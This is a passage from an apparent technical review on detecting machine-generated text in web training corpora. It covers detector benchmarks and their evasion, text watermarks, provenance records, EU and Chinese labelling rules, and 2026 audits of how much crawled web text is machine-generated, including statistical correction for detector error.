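The results for short texts fit a finding by Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection*. In zero-shot methods, scores fluctuate much more from token to token at the beginning of a text than later on, and a ten-word text ends before the fluctuation subsides.

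The two models that Pangram missed, davinci-002 and babbage-002, are completion models, which continue a text and have no chatbot training. RAID found the same weakness in other detectors. Dolezal and colleagues argue that this weakness matters little for their purpose, because few people used such models once ChatGPT was available.

The researchers chose Pangram, which later gave them a grant for using its service. They say they applied for it only after making the choice. Their reasons for preferring Pangram to Desklib are not very strong, however. Desklib did about as well on length and model family and better on model version, so the decision rested on Pangram's advantages on HTML and language. Both advantages are less relevant to the main study, where the researchers extracted the text from each page's code and kept only English.

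The tests were also small, with 20 human and 20 machine-generated samples in each length range. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts would still make no mistakes on 20 of them more than a third of the time, so a perfect result in one range is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. The HTML test used only machine-generated text, so it shows whether web code can hide a model's writing but not whether code can make a human page look machine-generated. That second error would lead a developer to discard good data.

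### Paraphrased, edited and imitative text

Paraphrasing is the best-known way to evade a detector, but its effect depends on the detector and the paraphrasing program. In RAID, paraphrasing cut GLTR's sensitivity by 15 points, barely affected Binoculars and raised Originality's sensitivity from 85.0% to 96.7%. Dugan and colleagues suggest that an alteration can make text more like a detector's training data. A paraphrase by a language model is still machine-generated, and a detector may recognize the second model's style better than the first's.

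Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, found something similar when they had GPT-4o paraphrase human tweets. A classifier they trained on examples of this output was 90.0% accurate after one round of paraphrasing and 94.0% after three. Each round presumably replaced more of the person's wording with the model's. Repeatedly running one's own writing through a chatbot is therefore likely to make it easier to detect.

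Human editing seems to make detection harder than editing by a model does. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study of 6,500 texts in which expert human editing made machine-generated text less detectable, while text edited by a model still did not pass as human. It also reports that detectors are poor at identifying which parts of a document a person wrote and which parts a model wrote. On 1,445 texts written jointly by people and a model, the best combination of methods reached a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement with the true labels and 1 is perfect agreement. In almost half of the texts, stretches by one author averaged three sentences or fewer. Such short stretches give a detector little evidence, so a developer would find it hard to remove a model's contribution and keep the person's.

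People can also train a model to imitate human writing. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models (trained them a little further) on either 800 or 2,000 human tweets. They chose the tweets at random, so the models learned the general style of Twitter rather than one person's. Tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model. They then had the original and tuned models write tweets on 11 controversial topics, such as abortion and Brexit.

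The original GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis, but fine-tuning removed most of these differences. With equal numbers of human and generated tweets, guessing would be right half the time. GPTZero's accuracy fell from 94.5% for the original model to 49.4% for the version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets. Human readers were right 61.2% of the time for the original model and 53.9% for the fine-tuned one.

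A classifier trained on the tuned model's own output was 71.6% accurate, much better than GPTZero but down from 99.9% for the original model. Apart from sampling error, 71.6% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.43, so the imitation was still far from human writing. But an operator could keep the tuned model private, leaving outsiders without those training examples, and examples from similar models were a poor substitute. For one small tuned Llama, accuracy was 86.4% with examples from the same model and 78.2% with examples from a version that differed only in how many tweets it was trained on.

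These experiments used single tweets, which are hard to classify even when the model that wrote them hasn't been fine-tuned. Longer texts, or many posts from one account, would provide more evidence. But many free-text answers in surveys and annotation tasks are about as short as tweets, so low-effort imitation could defeat a detector there even if it couldn't disguise a whole web page. Dawkins and colleagues didn't try to evade any specific detector, so their results may understate what a determined person could do.

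### Models newer than the training data

In Pangram's own tests, its classifier detected nearly all text from unfamiliar models. Emi and Spero report a sensitivity above 99.6% on seven such open models, at a false positive rate of 1%. A few months later, they reported at least 99.7% on GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3. In independent tests, Nakajima and Mizuno also found that detectors usually work on new model versions, but they recorded one near-total failure, so good results on past versions don't guarantee that a detector will work on the next.

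Text from newer models is not always harder for zero-shot detectors to identify. In August 2026, Han and colleagues reported that Fast-DetectGPT, with GPT-2-XL as the scoring model, had an average AUROC of 0.82 on text from GPT-4-Turbo and 0.90 on text from the later GPT-4o. DetectGPT's averages were 0.69 and 0.74. Both detectors did worse on these two models than in their best results on small models. Of the three kinds of text tested, answers to Reddit questions were the easiest for both to detect.

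Few tests cover the chatbots that people use now. RAID's newest OpenAI model is GPT-4, and both Dolezal and colleagues and Dawkins and colleagues stopped at GPT-4o. *SnapJudge*, from October 2026, covers frontier models, with false positives limited to 0.1%. Its developers report that their detectors caught more than 88% of prose passages shorter than 100 words and more than 80% of mathematical proofs of that length. The detection rate of Pangram 4, which they tested for comparison, depended much more on length. The developers were promoting their own detectors, so the result needs an independent test, but it suggests that recent models still leave detectable traces in short passages.

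### Shortcuts in a benchmark

A detector's high score means little if the test texts contain obvious clues to their origin. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (Dingfelder and Riess, 2025) found such clues in DetectRL, a popular benchmark with 56,000 entries from four models. Many texts still included the chatbot's remarks to the user, such as "Sure! Here is the abstract", or a refusal to do the task. These patterns appeared in 98.5% of the texts from Claude-instant, an early Anthropic model, and about 95% of its texts began with a phrase like "Here is". The patterns also appeared in roughly 30% of texts from Google's PaLM, 14% from Llama 2 and 2% from ChatGPT.

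To test whether a detector relied on these phrases, Dingfelder and Riess trained one on the Claude texts. It classified 99.9% of ordinary test texts correctly. When they added a typical chatbot opening to 560 human texts, it classified only 68 of them (12.1%) as human. A second detector, which they trained after removing the patterns, still classified 97.1% as human. The first detector had evidently learned to classify any text with such an opening as machine-generated, regardless of what followed.

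This makes the 99.9% figure a poor measure of how well the detector recognises Claude's prose. But the detector had learned more than the opening phrases. When Dingfelder and Riess trained a detector on Claude's scientific abstracts and tested it on other kinds of text and other models, its AUROC was 0.878 both with and without the patterns in the test texts. Detectors trained on cleaned abstracts scored lower, at 0.846 and 0.854. Published scores for transfer to new domains may therefore be sound, but scores are probably too high when the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of Claude text. The size of the error is unknown because Dingfelder and Riess did not rerun the full benchmark on their cleaned data.

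These detectors had transfer AUROCs of around 0.85, but at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, each caught only 16% to 18% of machine-generated texts. Cleaning the benchmark removes misleading clues, but it doesn't make the detectors sensitive enough to find most machine-generated text at such a low false-positive rate.

Some researchers have tried to keep this flaw out of their benchmarks. Emi and Spero removed common chatbot openings from their test texts and rejected answers of fewer than 50 words, many of which were refusals. Dugan and colleagues revised their prompts to reduce such commentary and filtered out failed generations. People who publish chatbot text on the web usually delete the opening line first, so a detector that relies on that line would miss their pages. It might also flag a human-written article that quotes such a line.

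## Watermarks, dates and other evidence of origin

The detectors in the previous section look for differences between how models and people write. A developer can also look for evidence of where or when a text originated. The company that runs a chatbot can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in its output or attach a signed record to the files it produces, and a web archive records the date on which it copied each page. Such evidence could remain useful even if chatbots no longer had a recognisable style, but it exists only where somebody added a watermark or signed record, or kept the date.

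### The green-list watermark

At most points in a sentence, a chatbot has several acceptable next tokens and picks one at random, according to their probabilities. A watermark makes that pick follow a secret rule. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) uses the preceding token to set a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and then raises the scores of the green tokens before the model picks. Anyone who knows the rule can later rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without running the model.

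Their simplest version bans red tokens altogether, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". The practical version adds a constant $\delta$ to each green token's score, which multiplies its weight by $e^\delta$, or about 7.4 for $\delta=2$. This mostly affects choices between words of similar probability. If a green word and a red word would otherwise be equally likely, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. If the red word would otherwise have a 99% chance and the green word 1%, the green word's chance rises only to about 7%.

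Let $G$ be the number of green tokens in a text of $T$ tokens, and $\gamma$ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A person who doesn't know the rule will use about $\gamma T$ green tokens, and the test measures the surplus in standard deviations:

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

For 200 tokens and $\gamma=0.5$, a human text should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A text with 130 has a $z$ of 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which about 3 in 100,000 human texts should exceed. If rewriting leaves only 110 green tokens, $z$ falls to 1.41, which about 8% of human texts would exceed. Each token's green list depends on the preceding token, so replacing one token also removes the evidence from the next. If the replacements are at random positions, reducing the count from 130 to 110 requires replacing about 42% of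 the tokens.

Real watermarked text can start well above 130. In an experiment with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found an average of 159.5 green tokens in 200, and the test detected 98.4% of the watermarked texts. Most misses were predictable passages, including human text that the model had memorised.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. At the same rate of green tokens, a 50-token answer has an average $z$ of 4.2, so nearly half of such answers would fall below the threshold. Mixing watermarked text with human text also weakens the signal. A typical 200-token watermarked paragraph scores 8.4 by itself, but a page that combines it with 800 tokens of human text scores only 3.8. A developer could score passages separately, but this would create more chances for a false alarm.

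A false-positive rate of three in 100,000 would be excellent for corpus cleaning. Even if people had written all of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents, the test would wrongly flag only about 290,000 of them. But the formula assumes that each token adds independent evidence. If a person keeps repeating a phrase that contains a green token, the test counts that token every time, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated sequence once. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in three settings the test wrongly flagged 56, 34 and 12 of 500 texts, each time more than the theory predicts. It attributes the excess to the normal approximation behind $z$. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, at least for 200 tokens and a threshold of 4, where the exact binomial probability is about 2.5 in 100,000. Repetition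 seems a more likely cause. Whatever the cause, a developer should measure the rate on old human-written pages before relying on the formula.

### SynthID-Text in live use

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues described in Nature in 2024, runs a tournament among several candidate tokens instead of giving green tokens a fixed bonus. It draws the candidates from the model's own probabilities, and a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which one wins.

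If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely in a round with two candidates, and the key favours "overcast", then "overcast" wins unless both draws are "grey", so its chance rises from 50% to 75%. When the key favours "grey", the chance of "overcast" falls to 25%. Over many contexts each word still appears half the time, but someone with the key can check whether the favoured word won more often than chance. A favoured word with a 99% probability rises only to 99.99%, so predictable text again carries hardly any watermark.

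Google's researchers compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses from its Gemini chatbots and found no statistically significant difference, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably harm the answers. But it is little help in estimating how many watermarked answers a detector would still recognise after people had edited them and put them on the web, which a corpus developer needs to know.

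Google had added the watermark to Gemini earlier in 2024. Anthropic adopted a version of the same method two years later, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before Anthropic adopted the method. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably when a customer changes the sampling settings. It is less clear whether ChatGPT's text is watermarked. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) describes SynthID watermarks and signed metadata for images but mentions no mark for text.

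Detecting these marks requires the provider's key, and a key for Claude cannot detect Gemini's marks. Anthropic offers its text detector only in a private preview, to regulators, journalists, independent researchers and similar bodies, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. It is unclear whether a rival laboratory cleaning a web crawl would qualify. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, proposes a central service that would pass a submitted text to every participating provider's detector. This might suit a newspaper checking an article, but a developer filtering billions of pages would probably need to run the detectors itself. Providers have a good reason to keep their keys private, because a key would help people forge or remove the mark.

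Detecting a watermark without the key is much harder. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to confirm Claude's watermark using only prompts and answers. The test asks a model to write a number and then choose one of four fruits. Since the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, the number should affect the choice in a consistent way. A published version of the test found no sign of a watermark in ten configurations of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

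In a redesigned version of the test, Fable's probability of giving one fruit varied by 57 percentage points with the number's last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that had no announced watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. After Anthropic started watermarking one of the two comparison models, that model showed a shift of the same size. This makes the watermark the most likely explanation, although an unwatermarked Qwen model also showed a shift of 59 points. A developer cannot run this test on collected web pages, because it requires asking the model specific questions.

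### Text without a usable mark

Most of the model text already on the web has no watermark, and nobody can add one retroactively. Apart from Gemini's output, very little of it came from a service known to have marked text before August 2026.

Open-weight models will keep adding unmarked text to training corpora. The provider of a closed model controls the program that picks each token, but someone who downloads a model runs that program themselves and can leave the watermark out. One response is to train the watermark into the model's weights. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that a model can learn to produce strongly watermarked text by imitating a watermarked model. But fine-tuning the model on normal text removed the watermark, and fine-tuning is one of the main reasons people download open models.

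Even when a model watermarks its output, detection depends on how many of the words the model chose. If Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's essay, Anthropic expects too few changes for the mark to be detectable. If Claude translates the essay, the whole translation carries the mark, because Claude chose every word. A developer who deleted all marked pages would therefore lose faithful translations of human books, which could matter a lot for languages with little text online. Conversely, text that Claude wrote may lose its mark when another program or a person translates it. Developers can also erase marks themselves if they have a model rephrase web pages, because this replaces the original wording.

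Better engineering can make a watermark harder to remove, but there is a limit. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously harming the text. They prove that under two main assumptions no strong watermark exists, even if the attacker has no key and does not know the method. The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a text is still a good answer. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality and that, over many steps, can reach a wide range of other good answers. A watermark with few false positives can mark only a small part of that range, so after enough changes the text will probably no longer carry the mark.

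Zhang and colleagues removed three language-model watermarks in this way, with only minor loss of quality. They also expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models get better at judging and editing text. The theorem doesn't quantify the effort the attack takes, though, and paid annotators are likely to accept more effort than people who publish web pages.

### Traces in the next model

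A watermark can also reveal that a model was trained on marked text. Because the same preceding tokens always give the same green list, the model picks up a slight preference for green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that the watermark's owner can detect this preference. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, reports that in experiments with fine-tuning on instructions and answers, the p-value fell below $10^{-5}$ when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the model had never seen marked text.

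The test can be this sensitive because the auditor can generate as much text as they want from the new model. Suppose 51% of its tokens are green, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A single page would not reveal the difference, but about 45,000 tokens would be enough for a p-value of $10^{-5}$, if each token gave independent evidence.

A positive result means that marked text was in the training data. It doesn't identify which pages were marked, so it can't be used to clean a corpus, but a developer who has the key could train a small model on a sample from a source to find out whether that source is contaminated. Detection is harder after pretraining on a web crawl than after fine-tuning, because the marked text may be a much smaller share of the data and come from several providers with different keys. The trace may also be fainter for watermarks that barely alter a model's probabilities.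 *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* reports that models need many more examples to learn those, and SynthID-Text aims to change the output as little as possible.

### Keeping only old text

A date cut-off needs no key and no cooperation from providers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so a page that an archive copied before then cannot contain its output. Such a page may still contain machine translation, template spam or text from earlier models, but these are a much smaller problem than the machine-generated text that came later. Emi and Spero used the same reasoning to choose the human-written documents for training Pangram. A cut-off also treats all writers alike, whereas a detector may discard the work of people whose style resembles a chatbot's.

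By December 2026, a date cutoff excludes four years of news, science, law and software documentation. The amount of excluded text grows every year, while the benefit stays the same. A developer might reasonably use pages from before the cutoff for general prose and accept newer ones only from sources with some other evidence of origin.

The wordfreq database records how often people use words in more than 40 languages, drawing on sources such as Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, books and social media. In September 2024 its maintainer, Robyn Speer, announced that the data would not be updated beyond 2021, because generated text had made later word counts unreliable. Speer's example was "delve", which ChatGPT used far more than people did. Another reason was that Twitter and Reddit had closed off or begun charging for data that the project used. Word counts are especially vulnerable to generated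 text because the words that a chatbot overuses directly change the counts. Word frequencies also change slowly, so a frozen list remains useful for longer than a frozen corpus of facts.

A cut-off depends on accurate dates, and web pages have several. The archive's own capture date is the most reliable, since the text must have existed by then. The site's owner or software sets the publication date shown on the page, so it can stay at 2019 after the owner has a chatbot rewrite the article, or change to today's date when the text is the same. A server's "last modified" date may only record when software rebuilt the page.

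A cut-off based on capture dates is safe, but it also discards some older text. Common Crawl doesn't copy the whole web, so a page from 2015 may first appear in a crawl from 2024. Deduplication can make this worse. If a pipeline pools many crawls, as Olmo 3's did, and keeps a later copy of a page, it loses the evidence that the text is old. Saving each text's earliest capture date before removing duplicates would prevent that.

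### Signed records and marking laws

A signed provenance record is metadata that identifies which tool made or changed a file, with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers, software companies and AI providers share. Puccetti points out that such a record is hard to forge but easy to lose. It also works only in formats that can store it, such as images and PDFs, so text copied from a chat window has no record.

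Records of this kind are lost when text is extracted for a corpus, because the extractor keeps the words and discards the rest of the file. A developer could read the record before extraction and store it with the text, which might be worthwhile for academic PDFs. A watermark is in the choice of words, so it should survive extraction, as it survives copying and pasting, if the extractor leaves long passages intact.

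Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems new to the market, and older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

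A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must watermark texts of at least 200 tokens and offer a way to detect the mark. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their watermark detection interoperable, for instance through a standard interface or a shared service. If corpus developers get access, this could reduce the difficulty of each provider having a separate key.

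Several gaps will remain even if every provider complies. The 200-token exemption (about 150 words) covers many of the written answers that annotators and survey participants give. The Act also exempts assistive uses without defining them, and Puccetti suggests that standard editing and grammar correction may qualify. The European Commission listed 103 signatories to the code's section for providers by 18 November 2026, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, which make widely used open-weight models. Providers that have not signed must still obey the law if they serve the European market, but they can choose another method and must then show that it is adequate.

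Publishers have a separate duty to label generated text on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission, the duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a chatbot-written article that an editor has checked can appear without a label.

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require a visible notice on much generated content, including text from chatbots, and a hidden label identifying the provider in the metadata of generated files. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. Providers may omit the visible notice for users who request this and accept responsibility for labelling the content. The hidden label is lost when a pipeline extracts the text, as is a visible notice in the form of an icon. A notice written in the body of the page can survive, and a developer could search for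 it, but an extractor may well remove it along with the menus and footers.

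## Audits of the crawled web

Most machine-generated text on the web has no usable watermark or label, so auditors have to estimate its share by running a detector on a sample of pages. Several teams published such audits in 2026. Their headline figures range from 10% to 50%, mainly because they counted different things.

### Five audits

In the largest audit, published in October 2026, Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. For each snapshot, they sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for domains with links from many well-linked domains. They sampled the high-PageRank tiers more heavily, because a simple random sample would contain few of those domains, and then weighted the results to match the whole crawl. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about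 80 English words), and 58% of captured pages met this threshold.

They estimate that a model had generated or edited text on 23.6% of these pages in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 32.8% for pages only in English, 20.2% for pages that mix English with another language, and 17.0% for pages with no English. It varied even more by domain type, from 29.5% on .com to 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. It was 11.6% in the most central tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the least central, which is mostly small businesses and personal sites. These gaps narrowed only slightly when the team compared groups with the same mix of other characteristics.

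The estimated share of machine-generated text was 30.2% among pages of 300 words or more and 15.2% among pages under 150 words, although this comparison assumes that the detectors are equally sensitive at both lengths. None of the five audits tested a finished corpus, which could contain a higher share than the crawl it came from because corpus pipelines discard many short pages. But a corpus that pools many years of crawls also contains a lot of older text, which could lower the share. Working back from the growth rates of Visokay and colleagues gives a share of about 16% for English-only pages in January 2025, just after the last crawl in Olmo 3's corpus.

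*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, reported a much lower figure. The researchers drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. Like Visokay's team, they used Pangram's open detector (the larger EditLens model), and they reported the share of pages it flagged without correcting for the detector's errors. It flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl, and 35% of those with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl give a date, according to the Pew Research Center, and they are not a random subset. If they were, the two figures would be consistent with about a quarter of the crawl's pages being newer than ChatGPT.

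Dolezal and colleagues looked only at new material. They drew monthly samples of web pages that the Internet Archive had first copied between August 2022 and May 2025. From each English page they took the longest paragraph, if it had at least 100 words, and ran it through Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of the paragraphs as written by a model or with its help.

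Graphite, a marketing agency that works on search traffic, counted only articles. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), it took 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. Mainly machine-generated articles made up 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025. The share then levelled off, at 49.9% a year later. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles are no longer purely human or purely machine-written, which a two-way count cannot show.

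*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites. It ran Binoculars on 15 pages from each of 117,069 English sites, and a simple classifier then used the spread of the 15 scores to decide whether a model had written most of the site's prose. The classifier flagged 7.3% of all the sites. It flagged 2.0% of those that first appear in the sample in late 2022, 25.0% of those that first appear in the first half of 2025, and 20.9% of those that first appear in the first half of 2026.

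| Audit | What it counted | Share with model text | Corrected for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language in an August 2026 crawl, with at least 500 characters of main text | 23.6% | Yes |
| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only pages among these | 32.8% | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in a July 2026 crawl | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | No |
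| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived around mid-2025 | 35% | No |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 49.9% | No |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026 | 20.9% of sites | No |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread arises because some figures cover only recent pages and others cover whole crawls, where the share is lower because many pages were written before chatbots existed. The two 35% figures agree fairly well because both describe recent English pages. But both teams used Pangram detectors, which may share the same blind spots, so the figures are not independent evidence. Only He and Govindan made their main count without using Pangram at all.

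Visokay and colleagues found a machine-generated share of 32.8% in English-only pages, while the Pew team, one month apart and with the same detector, found 10%. Age does not explain the gap. One reason for it is that the teams gave the detector different text. Visokay's team extracted the main text and dropped pages with little of it, whereas the Pew team used Common Crawl's plain-text version of each page, which can include menus and footers. The teams also set different thresholds, and only Visokay's corrected for missed pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without text extraction, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures. They say this range brackets the Pew figure, but 10% is below the range, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

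The two teams agree much better on which domains have more model text. In early 2026 the Pew team's detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. In both audits the share for .com is about twice that for .org, and the shares for .edu and .gov are far lower. A developer choosing between sources can probably rely on this ordering more than on any of the percentages.

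Graphite's plateau is compatible with the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues found. If half of all new articles are machine-generated, the machine-generated share of all pages keeps rising for years as new pages accumulate. That rise would speed up only if models were also spreading to other kinds of page or their users were publishing more. He and Govindan found signs of more publishing. Among established sites in Bing's results, those now dominated by model text had a median of 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before, compared with 0.7 times for the other sites.

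A plateau can also appear when detectors fall behind new models. He and Govindan suspect that this caused the dip in their own figures. In September 2026 they built 67 sites with the latest version of Wix, a commercial website builder, and their method recognised none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. Pangram's commercial detector identified all 67 Wix sites. That result makes outdated detectors a less likely explanation for Graphite, whose three detectors each missed, on average, less than 2% of test articles from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

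Graphite suggests instead that publishers lost interest because machine-generated articles do poorly in search. A study by He and Govindan found little sign of a penalty in Bing, where the median rank was 12 for sites dominated by model text and 11 for others. Google may treat such sites differently.

### Correcting a count for detector errors

For prevalence $p$, sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of pages that a detector flags, $r$, is made up of correct flags and false ones:

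$$r = ps + (1-p)f.$$

An auditor knows $r$ and wants $p$, so they rearrange the equation:

$$p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

Researchers in many fields use this correction. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, calls it the adjusted count method and notes that it does not require perfect classification. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a name from the study of medical tests.

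The correction can move a figure either way. Take the 10% that the Pew team's detector flagged, and the benchmark sensitivity of 72.5% from Visokay and colleagues. With a false-positive rate of 1%, prevalence is

$$\frac{0.10-0.01}{0.725-0.01}=12.6\%,$$

but with a rate of 4.5% it is

$$\frac{0.10-0.045}{0.725-0.045}=8.1\%.$$

In the first case the detector misses more machine-generated pages than it wrongly adds, and in the second the false flags outnumber the misses.

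The 1% false-positive rate suits the Pew data better than the 4.5% rate, because the detector flagged about 1% of the pages that the Pew team drew from crawls before ChatGPT. Visokay's team got the 4.5% rate with the same detector but a different threshold and different text extraction. An auditor therefore has to measure a detector's error rates on the same kind of page as those being audited, prepared in the same way. Even the 12.6% estimate is only a rough correction, because it uses the sensitivity from Visokay's set-up.

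The correction hardly matters when detectors are accurate and prevalence is near one half. Applying Graphite's own average error rates lowers its latest figure from 49.9% to 49.6%.

The correction becomes unstable when $s$ and $f$ are close together, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by $1/(s-f)$ points. This is about 1.5 points for $s=0.725$ and $f=0.045$, but 2.3 points if $f$ is 0.285. The error rates are uncertain too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which deals with counting posts that break a platform's rules, gives an approximate variance for the corrected estimate:

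$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)+p^2\operatorname{Var}(s)+(1-p)^2\operatorname{Var}(f)}{(s-f)^2}.$$

At a prevalence of 10%, the formula multiplies the variance of $f$ by 0.81 and the variance of $s$ by only 0.01. An auditor looking for rare model-generated text should therefore put most of their effort into measuring false positives, which requires many pages known to be written by humans.

### Old crawls as a control

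Visokay and colleagues use the 30 crawl snapshots from 2019 to 2021 as a control. These contain huge numbers of pages from before chatbots, so nearly every page flagged as machine-generated must be a mistake. To check this, they ran Pangram's newest commercial detector on 20,100 of the control pages. The open detector had flagged 1,593 of them. The commercial detector flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593.

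The team then built a statistical model that estimates prevalence and error rates together. Each page has an unknown true origin, and each detector flags it with a probability that depends on that origin. The false-positive rates come from the control crawls and can vary with language, length, centrality and domain type. The sensitivities come from labelled benchmarks. Both rates can shift once after 2021, because newer chatbots write differently and web pages have changed. The model estimates prevalence separately for each kind of page, then averages the results, weighted by each kind's share of the crawl.

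For pages with English text, the team added Binoculars as a second detector. Two detectors help most when their errors are unrelated, because they then rarely flag the same human-written page. Of 1.77 million control pages, 5,278 were flagged by both detectors, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Their misses on machine-generated text were moderately correlated, which the model does not account for.

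The false-positive rates of 4.5% and 28.5% also come from the control crawls. Both are far above the 1% that the team had aimed for with each detector. The table shows the percentage of human pages flagged for each kind of page.

| Kind of page | Pangram's open detector | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| English only, .com | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| English only, .edu | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| English only, 500–900 characters | 3.7 | 6.9 |
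| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| English only, most central domains | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| English and another language | 28.5 | 2.8 |

Site templates are a likely cause of the 28.5% rate. False positives clustered on particular domains, and Common Crawl may label a page bilingual because of its menu or footer. The overall error rate of 4.5% is somewhat too high for a typical English page, because the sample contains so many central domains. Weighting each tier's rate by its share of all pages gives about 3.2%.

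Detection was weakest in languages other than English, where the open Pangram detector detected 36.3% of generated text and the commercial one detected 70.8%. More than half of the sample's non-English pages were in languages that appeared in none of the team's validation sets. The estimate for pages with no English is therefore uncertain. It ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% when the team changed the model's settings, while the English-only estimate stayed between 32.2% and 33.6%.

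The published interval for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, understates the uncertainty. If detector performance had not changed since 2021, the estimate would be 27.7%, although that assumption fits the data much worse. In a small pilot, the team let false-positive rates drift continuously and obtained final estimates from 9% to 22%. A rise in flags after 2021 can mean either more model text or more false positives, and researchers cannot tell which from the old crawls.

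Binoculars, the second detector, adds less to the estimate than the design suggests. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Pangram flagged, and its results are nearly uninformative in the fitted model. This fits He and Govindan's finding that Binoculars misses text from the newest chatbots. The estimate therefore depends mostly on Pangram. It may also be slightly too high, since the fitted model puts prevalence at about 1.9% in December 2021, when Pangram found almost no machine-generated text.

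Testing a detector for false positives on text from before ChatGPT's release requires reliable dates. Graphite measured a false-positive rate of 1.8% for Pangram's commercial detector on articles dated before the release, far above the two flags in 20,100 that Visokay's team found with a later version. Graphite relied on publication dates, apparently in a crawl from March 2026, so some of its "human" articles may have been rewritten with a chatbot since publication. Visokay's team used copies that Common Crawl had made before 2022.

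### What a filter would remove

A developer could use the same detector to clean a corpus. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 English-only pages and 1,000 bilingual pages, based on the estimated prevalences of 32.8% and 20.2%, the false-positive rates from the control crawls and a sensitivity of 72.5%.

| | English-only pages | Bilingual pages |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated or edited pages | 328 | 202 |
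| Of these, removed | 238 | 146 |
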